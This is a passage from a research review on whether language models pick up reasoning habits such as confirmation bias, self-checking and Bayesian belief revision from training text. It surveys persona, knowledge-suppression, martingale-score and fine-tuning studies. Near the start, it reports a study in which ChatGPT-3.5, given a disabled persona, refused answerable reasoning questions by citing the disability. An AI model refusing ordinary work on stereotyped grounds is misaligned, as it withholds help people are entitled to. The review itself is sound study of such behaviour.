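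People in the original experiment also preferred like-minded sources, even when those sources were less competent. Models could have learned this preference from what partisans write. They could also have learned from text *about* partisans, which often describes them as biased, and then behaved as described.

### Assigned identities and reasoning ability

Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person can sharply lower its scores on reasoning questions. In an early study, *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 identities and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as maths, law and medicine. On average, ChatGPT-3.5 scored about a third lower as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. As a religious person, it scored 69% lower on college chemistry than as an unspecified human. Yet it answered no when the researchers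 asked it directly whether disability has anything to do with mathematical ability.

About 58% of the disabled persona's errors were refusals in which the model cited the disability as a reason for not answering. The rest were wrong answers that showed no sign of the stereotype. ChatGPT-3.5 scored lower on at least one set of questions with 80% of the personas, compared with 42% for GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model.

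This is not motivated reasoning, because a religious person has no reason to welcome a wrong answer in chemistry. One of the study's three prompts also included an instruction to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which encourages the model to guess what the persona knows and can do. But the results show that a persona can prevent a model from using knowledge it has, so when a model with a partisan persona answers worse, biased weighing of evidence may not be the cause.

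### The community study

A model given a partisan persona might also just repeat what partisans have already said about an event. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) tried to rule this out in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* by suppressing the model's knowledge of an event before asking it to react. This is the most direct attempt so far to separate a community's habits from its beliefs.

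They define a community's epistemic stance as a probability distribution over responses to an uncertain claim, such as disputing it, suspending judgment, demanding evidence, looking for another cause or deferring to an authority. If a model has learned the stance and not just the community's opinions about particular events, the distribution of its responses should stay roughly the same when it no longer knows about those events.

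The study covers two pairs of opposed communities. Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers reacted on Telegram to the massacre of civilians in Bucha and the bombing of a theatre in Mariupol, both in 2022. American conservatives and liberals reacted on Twitter to the 2024 debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

Gerard and colleagues made models adopt a community's perspective by putting a sentence in the system prompt, putting a similar sentence before every question, or fine-tuning them on posts the community had written before the event. One sentence used in the system prompt was "You are a Russian military blogger analyzing events from a pro-Russian perspective".

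#### How the deletion works

To suppress knowledge of Bucha, the researchers first ran 100 texts about it through the model, along with 100 texts about related events, and calculated

v = average activity on texts about the event − average activity on texts about related events

The direction v represents what is specific to Bucha rather than to the war in general. The researchers then looked for attention heads whose output points in a similar direction and reduced their contribution to about 1% of its normal strength while the model answered.

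Before the intervention, the model filled in 92.3% of blanks about Bucha correctly. Afterwards, it filled in 1.3% correctly but scored 98% on unrelated facts. Indirect questions designed to recover the knowledge recovered it less than 5% of the time. When asked what happened in Bucha in 2022, the model described a town in Lower Austria with a castle.

The researchers then gave the model a prompt such as a statement that Western media were reporting alleged crimes by Russian troops in a Ukrainian town. A classifier sorted the responses into categories, and the researchers compared the result with the community's real posts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

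JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

pᵢ is the share of the community's posts in category i, qᵢ is the share of the model's responses in that category, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

#### Results

The table shows the averages over all events and communities.

| Model | Divergence from the community |
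|---|---|
| Adopts the community, keeps its knowledge of the event | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned on the community, knowledge suppressed | 0.11 |
| Prompted to adopt the community, knowledge suppressed (either kind of prompt) | 0.13 |
| Adopts the opposing community, knowledge suppressed | 0.30 |
| Adopts no community, knowledge suppressed | 0.44 |

Losing the event made little difference, but changing sides made a large one. The models that adopted a community also responded much more consistently than those without one. When the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt, the models with a community usually gave four or five of the same kind.

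How close 0.11 or 0.13 is depends on whether the study reports the divergence itself or its square root, which many researchers use instead. By the formula above, a divergence of 0.12 is the gap between a community that splits 70 to 30 over two responses and a model that splits 30 to 70, which isn't close. If 0.12 is the square root, the model would split about 56 to 44. The study's values correlate at 0.999 with another measure, the Hellinger distance, which suggests that they may be square roots.

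Models assigned the opposing side also came closer to a community (0.30) than models assigned no side (0.44). A Ukrainian persona responded more like a Russian blogger than a neutral assistant did. Part of the match may therefore come from the general manner of people who argue about a war online.

#### Why a prompt works almost as well as fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on thousands of real posts improved the match by only 0.02 over prompting with a single sentence. A simple explanation, under the repertoire hypothesis, is that the model had already learned how Russian war bloggers write, and the sentence was enough to select that style. All the models had been instruction-tuned, so the study can't prove that they learned this in pretraining, but developers probably didn't include many Telegram war blogs in their instruction data.

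A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt names the writer's side, and anyone who knows that a writer is pro-Russian can guess how they will respond to alleged Russian crimes. Fine-tuning may work for the same reason, since the posts quickly reveal the side. A model with one billion parameters did almost as well as one with eight billion, which suggests that the task doesn't require a subtle grasp of how the community reasons.

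#### Whether partisanship is enough

A partisan can react predictably without any unusual habit of reasoning. Suppose two readers see a report of an atrocity and both give it a likelihood ratio of ten. One thinks beforehand that there is a 50% chance the soldiers would do such a thing, and ends at odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. The other admires the army, starts at 1%, and ends at about 9%, so only this reader will call the report a fake.

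The deletion removes what the model knows about Bucha but not the persona's more general beliefs, such as that the Russian army behaves well and that Western newspapers lie. Those beliefs could produce the whole result.

The categories make this problem worse. Gerard and colleagues define stances as general responses, such as demanding evidence, but the categories they counted were specific to each event and community. For Russian posts about Bucha, one category was the claim that the event had been staged. For liberal posts about the debate, the most common category, with 68% of posts, was that Harris had been composed and Trump erratic, which is an opinion about the candidates rather than a way of handling evidence.

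The Russian bloggers' own posts don't show a stable habit across events either. About two thirds of their posts on Bucha fell into the staging and fabrication category, compared with only 6.5% of their posts on the Mariupol theatre. In the theatre posts, they more often accused Ukrainian forces of using civilians as human shields. They seem to have used whichever argument cleared their side in each case.

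That pattern could be motivated reasoning, if the bloggers accept weak arguments when they like the conclusion. To distinguish this from ordinary partisan belief, researchers could give the same model reports of equal quality about crimes by each side, measure its belief before and after each report, and compare the likelihood ratios. Partisan belief should affect only the model's belief before each report, whereas motivated reasoning should make the likelihood ratio smaller for the unwelcome report. A third report, on a subject neither side cares about, would show whether the persona is sceptical in general. Gerard and colleagues plan to extend their method to medicine, law and science, where some claims would have no partisan meaning.

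### The martingale test

Researchers can also look for confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes, by using the *martingale property* of Bayesian reasoning. Under this property, the average belief after seeing the evidence must equal the belief before. If a reasoner can predict that the evidence will make it more confident on average, it should already be more confident. This test doesn't require knowing which answer the model would prefer, or even which answer is right.

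Suppose a reader is 60% sure that a bridge closed and is about to ask a witness, who has an 80% chance of confirming the closure if it happened and a 30% chance if it didn't. The probability of a confirmation is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. By Bayes' rule, the reader will be 80% sure after a confirmation and 30% sure after a denial. The average is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, the same as before asking.

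Now suppose the reader explains away part of any denial and drops only to 50%. The average becomes 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. No single update proves that the reader is biased, but over many questions, the reader's beliefs will drift in the direction they already leaned.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement for language models. Over many questions, they fit the line

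belief after − belief before = M × (belief before) + constant

The slope M is the score. If M is 0, the starting belief doesn't predict the change. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With an M of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% would, on average, rise six points more than one that starts at 20%.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.04 per reasoning step in forecasting, 0.09 for the papers and 0.10 for the forum opinions. A tendency that appears in three different subjects comes closer to the definition of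 an epistemic habit than a reaction to a single war does.

#### Underconfidence and other explanations

A reasoner can fail this test without favouring its own opinions. Suppose a model is underconfident at first: claims it gives a 60% probability are true 80% of the time, and claims it gives 40% are true 20% of the time. Reasoning then brings its estimates to the correct figures, so those that started at 60% rise by 20 points on average and those that started at 40% fall by 20 points. M is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, a very large score, although the model only corrected its underconfidence.

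More generally, if the final beliefs are well calibrated for every starting point, the average change in belief equals the accuracy at that starting point minus the initial confidence. The test then measures only how badly calibrated the initial beliefs were.

He and colleagues have some evidence against this harmless explanation. Correcting underconfidence should make predictions more accurate, but in forecasting, setups with larger scores had less accurate final predictions. They did not find this relationship for the papers, and they couldn't look for it in the forum opinions, which have no right answer.

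The study measured beliefs by having GPT-4o read each model's reasoning step by step and give its own probability after each step. The score therefore reflects how the reasoning affected GPT-4o, which might have been too cautious at the start. Two people who did the same task for about twenty problems each mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but they could have been cautious in the same way.

Random measurement error is a less likely explanation. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that noise in the belief estimates biases the score. But if the first estimate is too high by chance, the next will tend to be lower, so independent errors push the score down rather than up.

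One prompt told the models to argue only for their existing belief, which should have raised the score, but all three negative scores in step-by-step reasoning came from this prompt, on decisions about papers. Across all setups, telling models to consider that they might be wrong lowered the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072. The score must therefore depend on more than how readily a model considers the other side.

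In the theoretical model of *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), an agent that only partly trusts its source can also drift toward what it already believes, so entrenchment need not come from a wish to be right. Language models can fail the test even without a real question. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which they violated the martingale property on simple artificial data.

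#### The role of later training

DeepSeek R1 scored clearly lower than the other models, which all scored about the same. R1 and DeepSeek V3, another model in the study, were built on the same base model, so the difference between their scores must come from later training. R1's developers had used reinforcement learning extensively to teach it to reason.

*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark that tests how models revise conclusions when exceptions turn up, is consistent with this. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, but almost none when Qwen3-32B used extended thinking on one type of task. Neither study tested base models, so it is unknown whether the entrenchment in ordinary chat models comes from pretraining.

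### Beliefs instilled through first-person reactions

All these studies look for bias that a model already has or that a persona brings out. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues reported instead training a belief into a model and checking whether it affected how the model interpreted events. Fine-tuning on short reactions to everyday events made their "incapable" models say "I don't know" more often. The experiment also tested a psychological theory.

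The theory is Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In this model, a single belief about oneself shapes what a person notices and remembers, how they explain events and how they cope. Someone who feels incapable may remember the one mistake in a good presentation and attribute the applause to politeness. Wu and colleagues therefore used a clinician-written questionnaire that tests attention, memory, explanation and coping separately.

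Although the training text contained only immediate reactions, the models' choices about what to notice or remember moved 8 to 21 percentage points toward the trained belief, and their choices about why something had happened moved 10 to 24 points. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect. Training on the half of the sentences that revealed the belief least also shifted the models' answers on the rest of the questionnaire, so the effect did not require sentences that nearly stated the belief.

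This resembles confirmation bias more than motivated reasoning, because few people would want to conclude that they are incapable. But it shows that a belief learned from a few hundred short replies can affect how a model selects and explains facts.

The effect also depended on how the text was presented. In Llama-3.1-8B, choices moved by 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, by 16.5 points when the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and by 11 points when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. Most pretraining text resembles the last two cases more than the first, since it records what other people think, so it might have a weaker effect per sentence, though not necessarily no effect.

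Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgments about Sam more than their judgments about themselves, as the repertoire hypothesis would predict. But their judgments about themselves and about Jordan, who never appeared in the training text, also changed, so the belief had partly become a default.

The shift also persisted outside the role used in training, where a system prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. With a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt, the shift was still 44 to 88% as large. However, describing the belief in a prompt, without training, reproduced most of the effects on behaviour. As in the community study, a description was often enough to bring out a pattern the model must have learned earlier.

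The "incapable" models gave up 9 to 14 points more often than the "capable" ones after being told that an answer was wrong, but none of the beliefs made models more likely to conform. The effect of the trained belief also depended little on the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score under a neutral opening, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the effect may therefore be a general preference for certain replies rather than a biased reading of each event.

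The questionnaire also asks how the respondent responds to evidence against the belief, which would have been the closest test of motivated reasoning. Wu and colleagues left this part out of their main analysis because 60 of the 343 training examples for each belief included a similar question. They did not test the models' response to contrary evidence in any other way, so an "incapable" model might change its mind as readily as any other after seeing a record of its own correct answers.

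## Training interventions that teach checking and backtracking

The "incapable" models of Wu and colleagues learned a gloomy way of explaining events from a few hundred short reactions. People also write down good reasoning, as when a student checks an answer by multiplying it back out and finds a mistake, or a forum user explains why they gave up on an approach. If models can learn these habits from text, developers could add more text that shows them. Researchers have studied this mostly with mathematical problems, where it is easy to see whether the checking worked.

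### Documents with procedures and documents with facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues traced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, back to the models' pretraining text. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions on simple arithmetic, equations or the slope of a line.

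For each answer, they estimated how much its probability would change if a given document had counted for slightly more in training. Let f be the log-probability of the answer and L the training loss on the document. The estimate is

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

Like Xia and colleagues' method, this method compares the gradients of the answer and the document (∇f and ∇L), but it also includes the term H⁻¹, which corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The correction seems worthwhile. When Ruis and colleagues deleted the fine-tuning documents that this method ranked highest and retrained a model, accuracy fell further than when they deleted documents chosen by gradient similarity alone.

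They ranked five million pretraining documents by influence for every question. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. For every slope question, the larger model's top 100 included code or mathematics for finding a slope, such as a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different.

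The five million documents were a sample of the pretraining text, so some influential documents with answers may lie outside the sample. But for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents in the sample that ranked outside the top 500 did contain the answer to at least one step.

Models therefore learn procedures as well as claims from pretraining text. But a procedure for calculating slopes is very different from an epistemic habit, because it doesn't include when to doubt an answer. The documents that helped with slopes mostly had no similar influence on other kinds of reasoning questions. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports a similarly specific effect. Training on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular skills, and which skills improved depended on the type of sequence.

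### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

Checking an answer is closer to a habit, because it can be useful on almost any problem. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 reported that such reflection emerged during reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI looked for it earlier in training. They took 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, gave each one questions with worked solutions that contained a planted error, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue.

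The six sets of questions included maths, code and trivia. In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set, the model reached the right answer at least once despite the error. One success is a low bar, but accuracy also rose with pretraining compute (the average correlation with the logarithm of compute was 0.76). A checkpoint trained on only 38 billion tokens could already write "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number".

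Models were less successful at correcting their own mistakes, which they did at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations. The questions in this test were especially hard because the researchers kept only those that every checkpoint of the same size had answered incorrectly. As pretraining continued, models became more likely to generate statements that they had made an error, but their success at correcting it improved less consistently.

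The wording of the addition also mattered a lot. Models did far better after "Wait, I made a mistake" than with no addition. Accuracy after a plain "Wait," was close to an average of those two results, weighted by how often the model went on to point out an error. This fits the repertoire hypothesis. Pretraining had taught these models to find errors after text in which the writer seems to doubt earlier work, but they rarely produce such text unprompted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous self-reflection in only about 0.6% of pretrained models' attempts at a standard set of maths problems.

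*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek started from, already reflected a fair amount before reinforcement learning, using words such as "Aha" and "wait". It also found that, after reinforcement learning, more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. *SRPO* (2025), by contrast, describes a model that hardly checked its work early in reinforcement learning but did so more often as training continued.

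These observations are compatible, since reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common. To show that this training created the behaviour, researchers would need to know how often the base model already produced it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) points out that a report of self-verification emerging in a trillion-parameter model leaves out that frequency.

### Four behaviours and a number game

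Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked whether a base model's existing habits determine how much it gains from reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target.

Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. A good player might notice that 32 is 8 × 4, so 25, 30 and 3 have to make 8. This is *backward chaining*, or working back from the goal. The player might then try to make a small number from 25 and 30, which is *subgoal setting*, and find 30 − 25 = 5. Multiplying by 3 gives 15, which is too big, so the player drops that idea (*backtracking*) and adds 3 instead to get 8. The player then checks that (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is 32 and uses each number once (*verification*).

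Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models with three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on this game using the same reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and a small bonus for correct format. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before the training, Qwen had shown all four behaviours much more often than Llama. Greater size alone did not produce all of these behaviours, since even the base version of Llama-3.1-70B seldom backtracked.

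To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, following instructions to use particular behaviours. All five sets of solutions included backtracking. After this priming, Llama improved substantially and reached Qwen's level. When the solutions contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two faded.

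When the researchers primed Llama with meaningless placeholder text of the same length, its score stayed at 30 to 35%. This suggests that Llama did not benefit simply from learning to write longer answers, which let a model do more computation.

### Wrong solutions with the right behaviours

In another control, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with a thousand solutions that all showed the behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as it had when primed with correct solutions. If models learned only claims, the false solutions should have been useless or harmful, so Llama must have learned something about how to work on a problem.

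The control is weaker evidence than it may seem, because reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers. The wrong solutions only had to get Llama to try several approaches, so that the reward could favour the ones that worked. A wrong solution can also contain many sound checks, such as noticing that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. In the arithmetic experiment by Wang and colleagues, networks stopped using their written steps when the training text too often broke the link between one step and the next, but wrong Countdown solutions may leave that link intact. A harder test would use solutions with bogus checks, in which the writer reaches 31, says it equals 32 and stops.

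Llama probably did not learn only to sound careful, since the reward depended almost entirely on the answer. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and tried one combination after another until it found the solution, which is further evidence that the behaviour is separate from the wording.

### Pretraining text chosen for its behaviours

The priming examples came from the same game as the test, so they provide little evidence of how widely the habit generalizes. Gandhi and colleagues therefore examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical pretraining text and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there.

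They assembled two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, one of the collections. The first set showed the behaviours, and the second hardly did. They had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, then continued pretraining separate copies of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the Llama trained on the first set matched Qwen, while the Llama trained on the second improved little.

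The behaviours transferred from general mathematical writing to a number game, and this took very little text by pretraining standards. The result is weaker evidence that models learn the habit from people. For the first set, the researchers told the rewriting model to include the behaviours in the thoughts, so Llama was partly learning from another model's reasoning. Qwen2.5's head start could have a similar origin, because earlier chat models helped produce its pretraining text. Training on the original web pages would reveal more about what human authors contribute.

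### Reasoning data from the start

Including reasoning text earlier in training could also benefit stages other than reinforcement learning. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained four eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text, with no added reasoning data. For the other three, 20% of the training mix was questions with worked answers, mostly in maths, code and science. All four then received supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data, and two went on to reinforcement learning.

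| Test | No reasoning data in pretraining | Reasoning data in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, after pretraining | 47.2 | 66.8 |
| Common sense and reading, after pretraining | 75.6 | 76.5 |
| Average after supervised fine-tuning | 26.6 | 35.9 |
| Average after reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 56.7 |

The right-hand column averages the three models, except in the last row, which shows only the model with the largest and most varied reasoning data. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so scores can be compared within a row but not between stages.

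Akter and colleagues conclude that later training can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. When they doubled the fine-tuning data for the model pretrained without reasoning data, its average score rose to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained with it. But that gap came mostly from code, and on science the two models were about level. The comparison also wasn't very even, because the second model had 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, probably far more than the extra fine-tuning gave the first.

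They also found that adding a small set of high-quality solutions to the varied reasoning data did not change the average score after pretraining (64.1 either way) but raised it by about four points after fine-tuning. This looks like a delayed effect and resembles the persona experiment, but here the fine-tuning used the same high-quality set, so the model may just have benefited from seeing it again.

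None of these tests measured how often the models checked their work. The worked answers contained mathematical knowledge as well as ways of using it, and either could have raised the scores. The best evidence on transfer is the second row of the table, which shows hardly any. Akter and colleagues attribute this to the tests, which mostly require common sense and general knowledge.

### Balancing facts against reasoning

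When the number of training tokens is fixed, including more reasoning traces leaves less room for facts. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off by training small networks on text about an invented world of 32 people. One training document might state that Nevaeh's assessor is Jesse, and another that Jesse's trainer is Delaney. A reasoning example then contains the question of who is the trainer of Nevaeh's assessor, along with both steps needed to answer it.

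The researchers trained the networks on all 1,024 facts individually but left some of the facts out of the reasoning examples. Every question in the harder test set needed at least one of these omitted facts. Networks trained on a mixture of facts and reasoning examples did better on these questions than networks trained on either alone. This also separates habit from belief, because the networks could combine facts in the way the examples demonstrated even when the examples had not included all of those facts.

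For a simplified network, Huang and colleagues also derived the best weight to give to individual facts in training. It is approximately

best weight on facts = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1))

where z is the number of steps in a chain multiplied by the share of facts that appear in reasoning examples. If that share is one half, the best weight is 0.50 for chains of two steps and 0.58 for chains of four. One might expect longer chains to call for more reasoning examples. Huang and colleagues explain that each long example uses up more of the training budget, which makes it more important to cover the facts.

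They trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of real text each, varying the share of worked solutions mixed with mathematical web pages. They measured each model's loss on the solutions to a set of school maths problems, where lower is better. The loss was 1.785 with no worked solutions in the mix and lowest, at 1.608, when solutions made up 20%. It rose to 1.768 at 50% and 7.513 at 100%. Only 277 million tokens of worked solutions were available, so the model trained on solutions alone was trained on the same text about 36 times and largely memorised it. The 20% figure is not a general rule, because the best share was higher when more distinct solutions were available.

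Introducing the solutions early was also best, although a moderate delay made little difference. With the total amount fixed, the loss was 1.744 when they were included from the start of training and 1.771 when they first appeared 40% of the way through. It rose to 2.411 only when they were all saved for the last fifth.

### The same corpus with and without reasoning traces

A few developers have replaced web text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026), by the company PleIAs and several universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Most of it consists of questions, reasoning traces and answers. The traces use a compact notation with symbols for certainty, doubt and verification. Models trained on SYNTH get no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so pretraining and post-training are no longer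 distinct stages.

The developers trained a model with about 600 million parameters on this corpus, then trained another copy on the same questions and answers without the traces. These are its scores in percent.

| Test | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 22 tests | 42.2 | 41.8 |
| Open-ended questions, 8 tests | 24.3 | 22.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.6 | 33.5 |
| NuclearQA | 45.0 | 35.0 |
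| ConflictQA | 38.5 | 42.4 |

The last three are among the eight open-ended tests. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people would answer with a popular misconception, so the gain of 9.1 points is the most direct sign in this line of work that reasoning traces can help with tasks other than calculation. NuclearQA, where the gain was 10.0 points, tests reasoning about a technical field. On the five tests of factual recall, the traces made almost no difference on average, so the gains don't seem to come from knowing more facts.

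On ConflictQA, however, which tests reasoning from a supplied context, training on the traces lowered the score by 3.9 points. A general habit of weighing evidence should have helped there too. Each version was trained only once, and the cross-tuning experiment on cognitive biases showed how much results can change with the random seed. The model trained on traces also writes one before each answer, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation at test time.

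SYNTH also teaches caution more explicitly, since about 20% of its questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The largest model trained on it declined to answer about 20% of topics from its training articles and 67% of topics from outside them. A comparable model trained on web text declined only 7% of the outside topics, though it had also learned more about them. When the SYNTH model did answer, its accuracy on checkable claims was 82% for training topics but 62% for outside topics, so it should have declined more often. Wikipedia supported 50% of the model's claims when the trace contained mostly certainty symbols and 41% when it contained mostly doubt symbols, but there was no such difference in the smallest model, which has 56 million parameters.

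Withholding an answer on unfamiliar topics is a habit by the definition used here, since the model also does it on subjects the corpus doesn't cover. But the developers did not train a version without the cautious examples, so it isn't certain that those examples produced the habit.

### Checking a welcome claim

Most of this work uses problems whose answers a model can check. In Countdown, for example, the model knows the target number and can see that 31 isn't 32. A news story has no such target, and a reader who likes its conclusion may find nothing in it that prompts a second look. A model could therefore learn to recheck all its arithmetic and still accept such a story without question.

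Checking can even serve motivated reasoning. A football fan who demands three camera angles only when a call goes against the home side is checking carefully but selectively. An epistemic habit depends on whether a model checks welcome and unwelcome claims equally, and researchers can't measure this by counting how often it writes "wait".

Results from finished models are mixed on whether the habit spreads. After supervised fine-tuning, the models that Yang and colleagues tested became firmer on maths questions but less firm on medical ones. The reasoning models in Kraishan's study were not reliably less biased overall, and working step by step makes base models underconfident on maths. More encouragingly, DeepSeek R1 drifted less toward its initial beliefs than V3 did in a test that included matters of opinion that can't be settled by calculation, although practice at checkable problems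 may not be the reason.

Developers can also train for belief revision directly, for instance on the answers of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. To test whether checking carries over to other subjects without such training, researchers could use the two versions of Llama that Gandhi and colleagues trained on mathematical text with and without the behaviours. Both versions would read pairs of medical studies that share a flaw, such as a missing control group. One study in each pair would support a conclusion favoured in the prompt, and the other would oppose it. If mathematical text teaches a general habit of checking, the first version should find more of the flaws than the second in both kinds of study. If it finds more only in the studies that oppose the favoured conclusion, the extra training will have made it better at defending that conclusion.

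## Training interventions that teach doubt and belief revision

A model can check a sum, but most evidence only makes a claim more or less likely. To handle such evidence well, a model has to change its confidence by the right amount, which may be zero.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested how evidence changes the confidence of two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models answered questions with and without a passage of evidence and stated their confidence in their answers. On science questions, GPT-4o's average confidence rose from 92.5% without a passage to 98.6% with a correct and relevant one, as it should. But it fell to 86.1% when the passage belonged to a different question, although an irrelevant passage should have made no difference.

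Some other departures from Bayes' rule are harder to judge. On maths problems, false working raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. These figures measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave, so the rise may only show that it trusted the working.

The 2026 review *Everything Is Prediction* points out that language models can also change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order. An ideal reasoner would draw the same conclusion from independent pieces of evidence in any order.

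### Learning from an ideal reasoner's guesses

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task in which a simple program can calculate the ideal belief update exactly. A language model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user has one of 624 possible sets of preferences, which the model never sees.

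A simplified example shows how the ideal reasoner works. Suppose there are only two kinds of traveller, thrifty and hurried, and the assistant initially gives each a probability of 50%. Every round offers a cheap slow flight, an expensive fast one, and one in between.

| Flight | Thrifty travellers choose it | Hurried travellers choose it | Prediction in round 1 | Prediction in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
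| Cheap | 70% | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| In between | 15% | 30% | 22.5% | 27% |
| Fast | 15% | 60% | 37.5% | 51% |

In round 1, the assistant recommends the cheap flight, which has the highest predicted probability (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%). The traveller chooses the fast one. Hurried travellers are four times as likely to do that, so the odds that this traveller is hurried rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. In round 2, the predicted probability for the fast flight is therefore 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 60% = 51%, so the assistant recommends it. This time the traveller takes the flight in between. Hurried travellers do that twice as often as thrifty ones, so the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

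The assistant was wrong both times, but each guess was the best one available. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant makes such guesses, a method they call Bayesian teaching. For comparison, they trained other copies on conversations in which the assistant always recommends the flight the user wants. In the example, the Bayesian conversations would contain "cheap" and then "fast", while the comparison conversations would contain "fast" and then "in between".

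Before this training, eight chat models reached between 37% and 58% accuracy after five rounds, compared with 33% for guessing and 81% for the ideal reasoner. Most of the models hardly improved after the first round. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that models without this training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help much. Models that had only been through pretraining did no better, so they showed no sign here of having learned to revise beliefs from human text.

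The table gives the average accuracy in the final round for the three smaller models that Qiu and colleagues trained. All the training conversations were about flights.

| Task | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 59% | 73% |
| Hotels | 38% | 52% | 63% |
| Web shopping | 52% | 63% | 71% |

Copying the ideal reasoner's guesses, including its mistakes, works better than copying right answers, probably because the guesses depend only on what the model can also see, which makes the rule easier to learn. In principle, both methods should teach the model the same thing, since next-token training rewards a model for matching frequencies, as in the castle example, and the ideal reasoner calculates exactly how often users with a given history choose each flight. But the training set had only ten conversations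 per user. Nothing in the conversation above points to "fast" in round 1, so a model trained on correct answers would need many similar cases to learn that "cheap" was the better guess.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. Every model was less accurate with them, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The fine-tuned models still improved from round to round, and those trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses did better than the ideal reasoner, whose calculation assumes consistent users.

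So a model can learn from examples how to update its beliefs and apply that method to a new subject. But flights, hotels and shopping all involve inferring a person's tastes from their choices. None involves testimony, where the model would also have to decide how far to trust the speaker.

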